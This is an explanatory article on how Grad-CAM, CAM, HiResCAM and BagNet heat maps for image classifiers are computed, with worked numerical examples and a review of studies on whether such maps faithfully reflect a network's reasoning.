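# Grad-CAM and BagNet heat maps: how they are made and what they show about a vision model's reasoning

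## What a heat map of an image classifier is meant to show

Grad-CAM and BagNet are two ways of producing a heat map for an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A heat map is a grid of numbers laid over the picture, with higher numbers for regions that, according to the method, mattered more for a given class. Software usually displays the grid in colour, with red for the highest numbers. People use these maps to find out what a classifier uses when it picks a class. How much they can learn depends on where the numbers come from, and therefore on how the classifier gets from pixels to a class.

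### From pixels to a class

The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which take in a picture as an array of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture has a value for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is an array of 150,528 numbers.

The first convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across this array. A filter is a little grid of weights, say 3 by 3. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects one kind of edge, because the products cancel to 0 on a patch of even grey but add up to a large number on a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. The grid of one filter's results is called a feature map, and each position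 in it is a cell. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, and so on through a dozen layers or many more. Training sets the filters' weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over a large set of labelled pictures to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. The usual training set is ImageNet, whose most widely used version has 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

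A cell in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A cell in the second layer depends on 3 by 3 cells of the first, and therefore on 5 by 5 pixels. The part of the picture that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. It widens with every such layer, and in many deep networks it eventually covers most or all of the picture. The feature maps usually get smaller in deeper layers. In VGG-16, which many heat map experiments use, the maps in the last convolutional layers are only 14 by 14 cells.

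The final part of the network turns the last feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. Some networks do this with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the mean of its cells. For example, a map with the four cells 0, 0, 2 and 6 becomes the number 2. The class score is then a weighted sum of these means. Moving the 6 to another cell would leave the mean unchanged, so the score doesn't indicate where in the map the high value was. Other networks, such as VGG-16, pass the feature maps through further layers in which every number can interact with every other.

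A final function, softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. If the middle score rises from 1 to 3, the probability of the first class drops to 49%, although its score is unchanged. So it matters whether a heat map is about the score or the probability. Grad-CAM and BagNet maps are both about the class score, before softmax.

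### Two ways to get a heat map

One way to make a heat map is to compute it from a finished network. This gives a post hoc explanation, meaning one for a model that wasn't built to explain itself. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) works this way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented it as a method for any classifier based on a convolutional network, with no redesign or retraining. The gradient of a class score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score changes when the cell changes slightly. For example, if raising a cell from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the score from 5.00 to 5.03, the gradient is 3. Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, adds the weighted maps, and enlarges the coarse result (14 by 14 cells for VGG-16) to the size of the picture.

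An older and more direct post hoc method, the occlusion test, is to cover part of the picture and measure how the class score changes. Repeating this for every part also produces a heat map, but the network has to run once per covered patch. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which Selvaraju and colleagues say takes orders of magnitude less computation. They show that the two methods produce very similar maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat, but one photograph is not enough to establish that the methods agree in general.

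The other way is to build the network so that it computes the map as part of classifying the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this with BagNet in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. BagNet limits receptive fields to small patches (9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version), computes a class score from each patch alone, and averages these scores over the image before softmax. The score from a single patch is its patch evidence, and the heat map is the patch evidence arranged by position in the image.

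Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, call explanations like BagNet's intrinsic because they are part of the model's own computation. The numbers on a BagNet map are therefore certain to have entered into the decision. However, this method can't produce a map for a different network that a hospital already uses. The hospital would have to replace that network with a BagNet, and Brendel and Bethge themselves describe the trade-off as giving up a bit of accuracy for interpretability.

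Grad-CAM, which requires no such trade-off, remains in heavy use. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and found that Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods. Researchers also apply it to vision transformers, a newer kind of network that lacks the convolutional feature maps for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed it. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these networks, 135 of them for visualisation only.

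### Four claims that readers draw from a heat map

When Brendel and Bethge collected the patches with the highest evidence for "tench", a large fish, they often found fingers in front of a greenish background. Photographs of tench typically show someone holding the fish up like a trophy. Suppose, then, that a classifier labels an angler's photograph "tench", and that the heat map peaks in the middle of the picture, where two hands grip the fish. A reader could come away with any of these claims:

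1. **Location.** The tench is at this place.
2. **Dependence.** The score for "tench" depends on this place.
3. **Property.** The network responds to a certain property of this place, for instance the scales of the fish and not the fingers around it.
4. **Combination.** The network combines its evidence in a certain way, for instance by adding up what it gets from the fish and what it gets from the hands.

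Each claim needs stronger support than the one above it.

A picture and a box drawn around the fish are enough to test whether a heat map locates the fish. Selvaraju and colleagues ran this kind of test on ImageNet pictures. They kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece and compared it with a human annotator's box. Mucsányi and colleagues object to judging an explanation by such a test, because the comparison involves the picture and the correct label but not the model. A map that highlights the fish could score perfectly even if the network gets all its evidence from the water.

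Showing that a network depends on part of an image takes an experiment on the network, such as greying out the hands and the fish and seeing whether the score for "tench" falls. Innani and colleagues describe a medical version, which covers the tumour region that Grad-CAM highlights and checks whether the prediction gets worse. They also note that a block of solid colour on a tissue slide does not look like any real tissue, and the network's reaction to that unfamiliar input distorts the measurement.

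Even a clean occlusion test doesn't show which property of the covered region the classifier relied on. Covering the middle of the photograph removes scales, fingers, outline and colour all at once, and the fall in the score cannot be divided among them. Testing a particular property requires changing it while keeping the rest the same, for example by editing out the fingers and leaving the fish whole. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own map, which easily locates a cat but leaves it unclear why the network answers "tiger cat" in particular. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) observes that the heat maps for several classes can be essentially the same, in which case the explanation for "Siberian husky" would be identical to the one for "transverse flute".

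Two invented networks, both of which use the fish and the hands, illustrate the combination claim. In the first, the fish and the hands each add 3 points to the score independently, so covering either one lowers the score by 3 and covering both lowers it by 6. In the second, the score gains 6 points only when the fish and hands appear together, so covering either or both lowers it by 6. An occlusion map made by covering one region at a time has two equal hot spots for each network. Software normally rescales each map to its own maximum before display, which makes the two maps indistinguishable. The networks can then be told apart only by covering both regions at once and comparing that drop with the drop from covering one.

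BagNet is unusual because its design fixes the rule for combining patches, which is to average them. Brendel and Bethge point out an odd consequence: a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. One heat map is not enough to work out the combination rule in a network without that constraint.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

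Research on heat maps uses two standards for judging an explanation. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also calls faithfulness "soundness" and "correctness".

A heat map can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose nearly all of a classifier's training pictures of cows show pasture. Given a photograph of a cow on grass, it predicts "cow", and the heat map centres on the animal. Painting out the cow lowers the "cow" score only from 9 to 8, while painting out the grass instead lowers it to 2. The network relied on the background, even though the map highlighted the cow. This can happen even when the map is computed correctly, because a cell over the cow in a late feature map can have a receptive field that includes the surrounding grass.

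This network has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A hospital's marker on an X-ray is a medical example. Mucsányi and colleagues note that ordinary training does not prevent a network from relying on such features alone, and that the network can still score well as long as the test pictures contain the same features. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons for wanting a heat map, so the neat map of the cow is worse than no map, because it would reassure someone who had good reason to worry. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats this mistake as confirmation bias. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language software, describes a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

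If the map had centred on the grass, it would have been faithful, but many viewers would have taken it for a malfunction. Their mistake would have been understandable, because a heat map that highlights a strange place can come from a bad method or from a good method applied to a bad network. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that viewers cannot tell which just by looking at the map. An expert cannot draw the correct map for comparison either. A farmer, for example, can outline the cow but cannot see which pixels the network used.

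In practice, researchers nearly always check plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 61 dental studies, 56 checked in some way, mostly by eye, whether the highlighted area was in the right place or made anatomical sense. Al-Hammad and colleagues report that none of them tested faithfulness as the review defines it.

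## How Grad-CAM computes its map

Grad-CAM extends an older method called class activation mapping (CAM), which works on fewer networks but divides their class scores exactly among the cells of the last layer.

### CAM: an exact split of the score

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) described CAM for networks that end with global average pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer has one weight for each combination of feature map and class, and it computes a class's score as the weighted sum of the feature maps' means.

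Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2 cells. The first, A₁, has 4 and 0 in its top row and 0 and 2 in its bottom row. The second, A₂, has 0 and 3 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row. The weights for "cat" are 2 for A₁ and −1 for A₂, so A₂ responds to something that counts against a cat. The maps' means are 1.5 and 1, so the cat score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2.

CAM does the same sums in a different order. It weights the feature maps first, adds them cell by cell, and leaves the averaging for last. Twice A₁ minus A₂ gives a grid with 8 and −3 in the top row and −1 and 4 in the bottom row. This grid is the CAM map, and its mean is 2, the same as the score. In symbols, with wₖ for the weight of feature map k, Aₖ(i, j) for its cell in row i and column j, and Z for the number of cells:

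score = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets is the CAM value of one cell. Dividing it by Z gives the number of points the cell contributed to the score. In the example, the top left cell added 2 points and the bottom right cell added 1, while the other two subtracted 0.75 and 0.25. This split is exact, but it is over cells of the last layer, not pixels. Many linear layers also add a constant called a bias to each class score, which belongs to no cell. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and report little or no effect on accuracy.

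Some popular networks, such as ResNet and DenseNet, already end in pooling and a linear layer, so CAM works on them as they are. In VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, the last feature maps go through fully connected layers instead. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, and trained the result on ImageNet. The share of pictures the network got wrong on its first answer rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for their VGG network and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%. The loss of accuracy is modest in most cases, but the map describes the rebuilt network and doesn't help someone understand the original.

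The kind of pooling also affects how much of an object the map covers. With average pooling, every cell that responds to part of the object raises the score, so training encourages the network to respond to the whole object. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each feature map, so one distinctive part can be enough for a high score. Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier GoogLeNet both ways. The two versions classified about equally well, but boxes drawn from the average-pooling version's maps were slightly more accurate, with an error of 56.4% compared with 57.8% for max pooling.

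### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM doesn't require changes to the network's architecture. Where a network has no single weight that ties a feature map to a class, Selvaraju and colleagues use an average of gradients instead. Software can compute this average for any convolutional network. Each step of the calculation relies on an assumption.

Grad-CAM first runs the network on an image and takes the score, before softmax, of a chosen class, which doesn't have to be the top-scoring one. It uses this score instead of the probability because the probability's gradient would also depend on the scores of all the other classes and would almost vanish whenever the network is confident. At a probability of 99.99%, raising the class score by 0.01 adds only about a millionth to the probability. Using one score assumes that it can be explained by itself. But the network's decision depends on how the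 scores compare, and the map for "tiger cat" doesn't show why that class beat the runner-up.

The chosen output can also be something other than a class score, such as a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" highlights the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" highlights its yellow cap.

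Next, the software works backwards from the score to the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient for every cell of every feature map there. This layer is a compromise, because deeper layers are supposed to respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers after it don't preserve position information. Selvaraju and colleagues tried earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 on the "tiger cat" picture and found that the earlier the layer, the less well the map located the cat. This is a reason to prefer the last convolutional layer for locating objects, but it doesn't establish that the layer holds everything the decision depends on.

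The gradient measures how a small change in a cell's response would affect the score. Using it assumes that this effect is a good guide to the cell's importance. Removing the response entirely could have a quite different effect if the layers above respond non-linearly, for instance because the score has levelled off.

Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over all cells of a feature map and uses the mean as that map's weight:

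αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score and ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is its gradient with respect to one cell. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which treats a filter's response as counting equally wherever it occurs. This is correct for a network that CAM can handle. Raising any cell of A₁ by 1 raises the mean of A₁ by a quarter and the score by a half, so all four gradients are 0.5. The fully connected layers of VGG-16 have separate weights for separate positions, so the gradients can vary from cell to cell, and averaging them hides the variation. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the layers above. They also tried using the largest gradient instead of the mean, and their localisation error was 59.96% rather than 59.65%, which is only weak evidence that the mean is better.

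The remaining arithmetic is short. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Adding the feature maps treats each one's contribution as separate, so two responses that occur together count for no more than their sum. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because they want only features that raise the class's score, and they expect negative cells to belong to other classes in the picture. Finally, the software rescales the grid, usually by dividing by its highest value, and enlarges it to the size of the picture.

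In the two-map example, the weights come out at 0.5 and −0.25, which are the linear layer's own weights divided by the four cells. The whole calculation then runs as follows:

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | CAM map (2A₁ − A₂) | Grad-CAM sum (0.5A₁ − 0.25A₂) | After ReLU | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
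| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's grid is the CAM map divided by 4. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that for every network with CAM's ending, the two grids differ only by the factor 1/Z, which rescaling removes. For these networks, Grad-CAM is therefore CAM with the negative cells set to zero. Grad-CAM applies the same calculation to all other networks, but there the cells are not guaranteed to add up to the score.

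### What ReLU and rescaling throw away

After the ReLU, the cells in the example add up to 3, although the score is 2, because the ReLU removed the evidence against "cat" in the top right and bottom left cells, which totalled −1. The finished map doesn't depend on how strong that evidence was. If every cell of A₂ were ten times as large, the score would drop from 2 to −7, but the map would still have 1 in the top left and 0.5 in the bottom right.

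Rescaling removes information about how large the remaining values are. If both feature maps were ten times as large, the score would be 20, but the heat map would again be the same. Even if the network detects hardly any sign of a cat, the map can have a deep red cell, because the highest cell gets that color even when its value is small.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for anyone to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.4 to about 10⁻²⁰, so its score was about 46 points below the score for "airliner". Yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this robustness to tampering as a strength of Grad-CAM. The "boxer" map does usefully show that the network's last layer still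 responds to a dog where the dog is. But someone shown only that map could not tell whether the network gave "boxer" a substantial probability or almost none.

Keeping the negative cells would also make the maps worse at locating objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from the maps, the localisation error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Negative values are awkward to display, too. CAM maps are normally rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. If the software does this by setting the lowest cell to 0 and the highest to 1, the bottom left cell of the example becomes 0.18, which looks like weak support for "cat" even though the cell is evidence against it.

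The same experiments suggest that localisation can be a poor way to judge such choices. One variant took the absolute value of every gradient, which erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. In the example, A₂ would get a weight of 0.25 instead of −0.25, and its cells would show up on the map as support for "cat". This variant had a lower localisation error than standard Grad-CAM, 58.19% against 59.65%. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs anyway. They thought the variant's maps looked a bit worse, and they point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test can't detect when a map mixes classes up.

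### Enlargement

VGG-16's 14 by 14 cells cover a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The software fills in the pixels by bilinear interpolation, which gives a pixel between cell centres a weighted average of the nearest cells. For example, a point halfway between the centres of a cell of 1 and a cell of 0 gets 0.5. The soft, rounded outlines of a Grad-CAM map come from this interpolation and don't show the shape of what the network responded to. Placing each cell's value over the matching square assumes that the value depends mainly on that square, even though the cell's receptive field is larger.

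Grad-CAM's coarse grid cells can miss thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for a program that outlines objects in photographs. In one failure, the maps missed the frames of bicycles, and they suggest the 14 by 14 grid was the cause. In another, the outlines included two people's faces but not their clothes. They suspect this happened because the network relied most on the faces. If so, the map may have accurately shown what the network used, even though it outlined the people poorly.

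### Guided Grad-CAM and negated gradients

To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combine Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, an existing method that computes gradients back to the pixels. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which keeps pixels that excite the network's filters and removes those that suppress them. The result looks like a sharp line drawing of the picture. Multiplying it pixel by pixel by the enlarged Grad-CAM map gives Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog.

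Selvaraju and colleagues report that Guided Backpropagation produces nearly identical pictures for different classes, and its picture for "boxer" has the stripes too. Only the coarse Grad-CAM factor depends much on the class, and it selects a region. The stripes appear in the product because they are in the region that Grad-CAM marks for the cat. Their presence therefore doesn't show that the network answered "tiger cat" because of them, and they may matter no more than the ears or the outline.

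The other variant recovers some of what the ReLU removes. It reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging, so the map highlights regions that lower the score. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the finished map has 1 in the top right, 0.33 in the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, since removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident of the class. The method doesn't test this prediction, but it is correct in the example, where setting the 3 in A₂ to zero raises the score from 2 to 2.75. However, this map also loses the sizes of the effects. Its top right cell is as red as the top left cell on the ordinary map, although the former took away 0.75 points and the latter added 2.

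### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues ran user studies and used Grad-CAM to find that a classifier was using gender as a shortcut to tell doctors from nurses. They also reported three tests that need no human judge once the pictures are annotated. Two test how well the maps locate objects, and only the third compares the maps with the network's behaviour.

The localisation test counts a picture as an error unless the network's class is right and the box drawn from its map fits the annotator's box. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt version that Zhou and colleagues had trained. Grad-CAM's error was lower because the unmodified VGG-16 misclassified fewer pictures, 30.38% against 33.40% for the rebuilt one. Among pictures with the right class, the box was right for roughly 64% with CAM and 62% with Grad-CAM. When each network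 was allowed five guesses, CAM had the lower error, 45.14% against 46.41%. The two methods also used different cut-offs for the box, 20% of the map's maximum for CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did about as well as CAM without anyone having to rebuild the network, so the test supports the practical case for using it.

Selvaraju and colleagues list the same error, 60.09%, for CAM and Grad-CAM on GoogLeNet, which already has the final layers CAM requires. This match is expected from the algebra, but the figure also appears in an earlier table by Zhou and colleagues, so it may not be a separate check of the equivalence.

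Neither method used boxes in training, which makes these results more impressive, but they still trail those of networks that did. With five guesses, CAM on a rebuilt GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9% on ImageNet's test pictures, or 37.1% with hand-tuned rules for drawing the boxes, while a GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%.

The second test is the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the object. In a harder version, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability) 60.30%. They did not include CAM. The threshold has to be applied before the maps are rescaled for display, because rescaling sets every map's maximum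 to 1. Part of Grad-CAM's score therefore depends on a value that readers cannot recover from the finished heat map.

The third test is the one that bears on faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues compared each heat map with an occlusion map of the same picture. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the patches in the same order of importance, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over 2,510 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the results were:

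| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion map |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Grad-CAM beat the three earlier methods in the comparison, and only its guided version did slightly better. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than they are. The ranking is plausible. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change from class to class, while an occlusion map depends on the score of one class, so the two are unlikely to agree closely. CAM has to run on a rebuilt VGG-16, which may explain part of its lower result.

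Although 0.254 is the best result, it is still a weak correlation, much closer to 0 than to 1. If the values on both maps roughly follow a bell curve, Grad-CAM and the occlusion test would rank two randomly chosen patches in the same order about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. The figure is an average over whole maps, so agreement on the few most important patches could be better. But it gives little support for reading a Grad-CAM map as a patch-by-patch record of what the score depends on.

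Some of the disagreement may be due to flaws in the occlusion maps. In most photographs many patches barely affect the score, so their order is largely random. Covering a patch can also raise the score, whereas Grad-CAM's ReLU sets such regions to zero. Patch size also matters. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels across for their "tiger cat" picture and chose 35 as the best trade-off between sharp and smooth, based on how the results looked. *CAMERAS*, a paper that proposes sharper heat maps, raises a more general objection. Occlusion methods use a fixed set of masks because nobody can test every combination of pixels, and a highly non-linear network may react differently to other masks. A low correlation therefore doesn't show which of the two maps is less accurate.

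The correlation also depends heavily on the network. For the question-answering network, Selvaraju and colleagues report 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. The same network's Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of only 0.136 with records of where people looked to answer the questions. In this case the maps were considerably closer to the network's behaviour than to human attention, as they should be for a method that is meant to be faithful. The method gives no way to predict whether another network's correlation will be nearer to 0.60 or to 0.25, so a user who needs to know has to run the occlusion test on that network.

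## Where Grad-CAM departs from the network's own calculation

One reason a Grad-CAM map can disagree with an occlusion test is that Grad-CAM averages the gradients of a feature map before using them. In networks that end the way CAM requires, this changes nothing, because all the gradients within a feature map are equal. In other networks, the averaging can highlight cells that had no effect on the score.

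### One weight for all positions

This example uses the same two feature maps as before (their values are in the table below), but the network has no pooling. A fully connected layer computes the "cat" score directly from the cells, with a separate weight for each one. In the top row, the weights are 2 for A₁ and −1 for A₂. In the bottom row, all the weights are zero, so those cells can't affect the score.

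The score is 2 × (4 + 0) − 1 × (0 + 3) = 5. The top left cell contributed 8 points, the top right cell took away 3, and the bottom row contributed nothing. Each gradient is simply the weight of its cell, so the gradients for A₁ are 2, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1, and those for A₂ are −1, −1, 0 and 0, with a mean of −0.5. Grad-CAM uses these means for every position:

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | True contribution | Grad-CAM sum (A₁ − 0.5A₂) | Finished Grad-CAM map |
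|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The finished map is identical to the one for the network with pooling. It has a half-strength hot spot in the bottom right, even though the score would be 5 whatever the value in that cell.

The same fault can hide a cell that matters. Suppose the weights for A₁ were 2 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row. A filter for blue might have weights like these if blue counted towards "kite" where the sky usually is and against it lower down. A₁ would then add 8 points in the top left and subtract 4 in the bottom right, but its gradients would average to zero, so Grad-CAM would leave A₁ out of the heat map.

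*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) points out that Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which can only scale the map's whole pattern of high and low values or reverse it. If the later layers amplify a filter's response in one place and reverse its effect in another, a single weight cannot represent both effects.

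### HiResCAM

The repair that Draelos and Carin propose, HiResCAM, is to skip the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

map(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

ReLU and rescaling follow, as in Grad-CAM. In the example, the sums are 8, −3, 0 and 0, so only the top-left cell is hot in the finished map.

For some networks this result is exact, and the proof is short. Suppose that the last convolutional layer feeds straight into one fully connected layer, which has a weight wₖ(i, j) for each cell and a bias b for the class. Then the score is

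y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + b

Raising a cell by a small amount raises the score by wₖ(i, j) times that amount, so the gradient is the weight. HiResCAM's value for a position is therefore Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j), which is that position's part of the sum. The values for all positions add up to the score minus the bias, and a position whose weights are all zero gets a value of zero. Grad-CAM replaces each wₖ(i, j) with its mean over all positions, so its products are no longer terms of the sum.

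In a network with global average pooling, every cell of a feature map has the same weight, wₖ/Z, so HiResCAM produces the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

The proof doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For example, a hidden unit might add two cells, subtract 5 and pass the result on if it is positive. If both cells are 4, the output is 3. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns each cell 4 points, for a total of 8. Setting either cell to zero would reduce the output to zero. Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for these networks, and that they know of no gradient-based method with one for every architecture.

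HiResCAM is therefore guaranteed to improve on CAM only in networks that have one fully connected layer and no pooling before it. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to get such networks for their main experiments. The guarantee covers cells, not pixels, and the finished map still does not show negative evidence or the size of the contributions.

Those experiments used PASCAL VOC photographs and measured the distance between each map and the contributions that the network added up. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every class, because its formula computes those contributions. In the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. These distances have no natural scale, so they show that the maps differ but not how badly a reader would be misled.

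In this study, Grad-CAM's maps were less faithful than HiResCAM's but more plausible to people. Forty-two online workers compared the two methods' maps for 250 pairs of a picture and a class, without knowing which method had produced which map. They chose Grad-CAM's map as the smoother or rounder one more often than HiResCAM's in all 20 classes, and as the one more focused on the object in 18. For aeroplanes, where Grad-CAM was furthest from the network's calculation, 60% of answers called its map more focused on the object and 14% chose HiResCAM's.

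The error can also make a sound network look faulty. Draelos and Carin show maps from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the network was using a shortcut. Draelos and Carin chose these scans as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

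### A network cut off from the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested heat maps on a network in which part of the picture cannot affect the score. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, so the first fully connected layer receives feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They set that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells to zero before training and kept them at zero throughout.

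The top five rows of cells have receptive fields that reach well below their own part of the picture, so pixels in the upper 170 rows can still affect the score, but those in the lowest 54 rows, 24% of the picture, cannot. After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights. It still worked as a classifier, probably because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

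Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of test pictures, each with one picture per class for 100 animal classes. Every picture had one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the bottom strip. For the first set, they joined the top 170 pixel rows of one validation photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. Because the joins look unnatural, they made the second set with the image generator DALL·E 3, asking for one animal stacked on top of another.

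Their measure takes the square root of the sum of squared map values in the bottom strip and divides it by the same quantity for the whole map. The correct result is 0. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 49 out of 100, and a map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its total squared value in the strip. The test included Grad-CAM and seven related methods, which differ in how they weight the feature maps:

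| Method | Weight of a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Mean of the positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient, counting cells with a strong response more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map serves as a mask over the picture | 19.9 | 18.5 |
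| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the class score after setting the feature map to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Result of a search for the map that, used as a mask, keeps the class score highest | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Share in the main pattern of variation among the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0 | 0 |

Removing gradients doesn't solve the problem. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM run the network on altered inputs and measure how the score changes, but they do only slightly better than Grad-CAM. They still give each feature map a single weight. If a filter for fur matters in the top rows, its whole feature map gets a high weight, so the fur in the bottom strip also appears on the heat map. EigenCAM does worse than a map with the same heat everywhere. It doesn't use the later layers, so the zeroed weights don't directly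 affect its calculation.

LayerCAM, which was not in the test, weights each cell by its own gradient if that gradient is positive (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*). At this network's last convolutional layer, it would also leave the strip blank, because the gradients in the strip are zero.

HiResCAM got a perfect result, but its maps were blank over the lowest 61% of the picture, even though only the lowest 24% could not affect the score. This is because enlarging the map turns the nine unused rows of cells into a blank area, and some pixels in that area can affect the score through the receptive fields of cells above those rows.

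The set-up was also designed to expose the fault. Ordinary training would not set the weights for nine of 14 rows to exactly zero, and most photographs don't have a second animal where the map is likely to go wrong. Grad-CAM's result also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 around the average of 22.7. The experiment shows that a network can classify well and still get a Grad-CAM map with heat on irrelevant pixels, but how often this happens with an unmodified VGG-16 is still an open question.

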